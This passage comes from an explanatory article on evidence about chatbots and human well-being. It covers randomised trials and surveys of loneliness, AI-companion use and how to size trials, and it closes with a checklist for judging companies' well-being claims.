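About 6 to 8 per cent of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety. The rates were very similar among people who received the chatbot's advice and those in the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Without the control group, the decline might have been attributed to the advice. Luettgau and colleagues removed the flagged replies before participants saw them and tested a single conversation in the general population, so their results are weak evidence of what happens when people in crisis talk to an unfiltered model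 for months.

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the season.

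People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people may talk for longer when they are lonely. Voice and topic were randomly assigned, so conclusions about their effects are firmer, though these effects were small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used a voice were a little less lonely than people who typed. But the engaging voice led people to talk for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect.

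### Going without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and blocked common AI assistants with a browser extension for either fourteen days or one day. Of the participants, 84 per cent used AI mainly to get things done rather than for company.

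Loneliness fell more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations of loneliness at the start (p = 0.03). In the trial by Fang and colleagues, where loneliness was scored from 1 to 4 with a standard deviation of 0.77, the same effect would be about 0.08 points. People who went without AI for two weeks also reported meeting more people in person, and some described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

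This is the best available evidence that ordinary use of assistants can crowd out human contact, but participants knew which group they were in, and the fourteen-day group earned $80 for complying while the one-day group earned $5.71. People who give something up for two weeks may also expect to feel better. In the fourteen-day group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, their departure could explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to correct for dropout and got similar estimates, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

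### People who use AI companions

The evidence on people who use chatbots mainly for company is mostly correlational. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. The 12 per cent who gave companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower well-being than the rest, with an estimated difference of −0.48 in the study's statistical model. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

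Companionship users also tended to have smaller social networks, so they may have turned to the chatbot because their lives were already going badly. Following people over time can help show which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same research group's second survey of users, about a year later. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three in the second survey, so low well-being could have led people to withdraw from others and talk to chatbots instead. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey.

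Loneliness and the use of chatbots for companionship may each increase the other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a twelve-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so predicted more loneliness later.

Public opinion leans the same way, but it is weak evidence of actual effects. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 39 per cent thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness. Nineteen per cent thought they did more to help, and most of the rest weren't sure.

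### Why the results conflict

Other experiments have found benefits. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people reported feeling happier after five-minute conversations with a chatbot than after journaling about the same topics. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people rated their loneliness before and after each day's conversation. These experiments made different comparisons from the less favourable ones and took their measurements at different times.

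| Experiment | Compared with | When measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* | Journal writing | Straight after each conversation | Happier |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Reporting loneliness without a chatbot | Daily for a week | Less lonely after a conversation |
| Luettgau and colleagues: personal advice | Talking to a chatbot about hobbies | Straight after, then 2–3 weeks later | Slightly worse, then no clear difference |
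| Zhao and colleagues: 14 days without AI | 1 day without AI | During the 14 days and 2 weeks later | Less lonely; broader well-being unchanged |

All four results could be correct. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot every evening and feels 1 point less lonely for the next hour. Because she now sees her friends less, she is 0.1 points lonelier during her other 15 waking hours. Over the whole day, her loneliness rises by 15 × 0.1 − 1 × 1 = 0.5 point-hours. Surveys before and after each conversation would show a 1-point improvement. An experiment would show the overall increase in loneliness if it stopped her using the chatbot for long enough that she went back to seeing her friends as often as before.

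The participants differed as well. Someone who uses ChatGPT for work may lose everyday interactions, such as asking a colleague for help, while someone with nobody to ask may lose nothing. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even if the effect on each group is not. Testing this explanation would require a trial that recruits enough isolated people to analyse separately and follows them for months.

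### How many people a trial needs

Most of these trials were too small to detect the effects that a typical user might experience. To compare the averages of two equal groups, a trial needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. This chance is called the trial's power. It produces the figure of 6,300 people per group mentioned in the discussion of training, for an effect of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 2:

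n = 2 × 7.84 × (2 / 0.1)² ≈ 6,300

An effect of 0.1 points on life satisfaction matters when a system has many users. A company that raised the life satisfaction of 100 million users by that much for a year would create 10 million WELLBYs. If it lowered their satisfaction by the same amount, a trial with a few hundred people would probably not detect the harm.

A trial needs fewer people if researchers also ask them the same question beforehand, because the analysis can then adjust for differences that already existed. If the answers before and after have a correlation of r, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − r². Life satisfaction answers given two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.59, which would reduce the number from 6,300 to about 4,100. Over several months the correlation would probably be lower and the reduction smaller.

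Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. They gained precision by surveying people up to five times. Assuming a two-sided test, their p-value implies a standard error of about 0.045, half of what a single comparison at the end would have given. The 95 per cent interval for the fall in loneliness therefore runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate.

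A small trial that does find a significant effect is also likely to exaggerate it. With that standard error, only estimates larger than about 0.09 count as significant. If the true fall in loneliness were 0.05, any significant estimate in the right direction would overstate it by more than 75%.

Rare harms require even larger trials. Suppose 7 per cent of people would get noticeably worse without an assistant and 8 per cent would with one. A trial would need about 10,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 participants in total, so the similar rates it found across groups rule out a large increase in harm but not one this small.

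Effects on people who don't use the assistant are even harder to measure. If a man stops asking his colleagues for help, they may miss his company or be glad of fewer interruptions. A researcher could randomly assign whole workplaces and survey everyone in them, but people who work together tend to give similar answers, so each extra person adds less information. If 50 people answer in each workplace and 2 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction lies between workplaces, the required number of people rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. Each group in the trial then needs about 12,400 people from roughly 250 workplaces.

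### Checking a claim about well-being

Suppose a company says its assistant promotes well-being, and its evidence is that 80 per cent of users said they felt better after a week. Six questions can help us judge that claim.

| Question | The company's evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome:** what did people report? | Whether the assistant had made them feel better | Life satisfaction, loneliness and time with friends, all chosen before the trial |
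| **Comparison group:** what would have happened otherwise? | None | Random assignment to the assistant, an alternative such as a journal, or no assistant |
| **Duration:** when did measurement stop? | After a week | After several months, with a further survey of people who had stopped using it |
| **Effects on non-users:** who else did it affect? | No information | Surveys of partners, friends or colleagues |
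| **Distribution of effects:** who gained and who lost? | One overall percentage | The share of people in each group who got much worse, with separate results for those who were lonely at the start |
| **Independence:** who ran the test? | The company's own staff | Outside researchers who published their plan in advance and could report any result |

The comparison group is the most important part of a trial, because without one a company can't tell whether its users would have felt better anyway, however many it surveys and however long it follows them. A behaviour test such as ImpactBench can't measure whether users' lives improve, but it can help a company decide which versions of an assistant are worth a trial.

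Independence is a matter of degree. Gloo directed the research behind a benchmark that reflects its own interest in faith, and four of the eleven researchers on the study by Fang and colleagues worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the product they tested. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and the second study reported findings that reflected badly on heavy use. But readers can't know about unfavourable studies that a company chose not to publish, unless it had to register them in advance.
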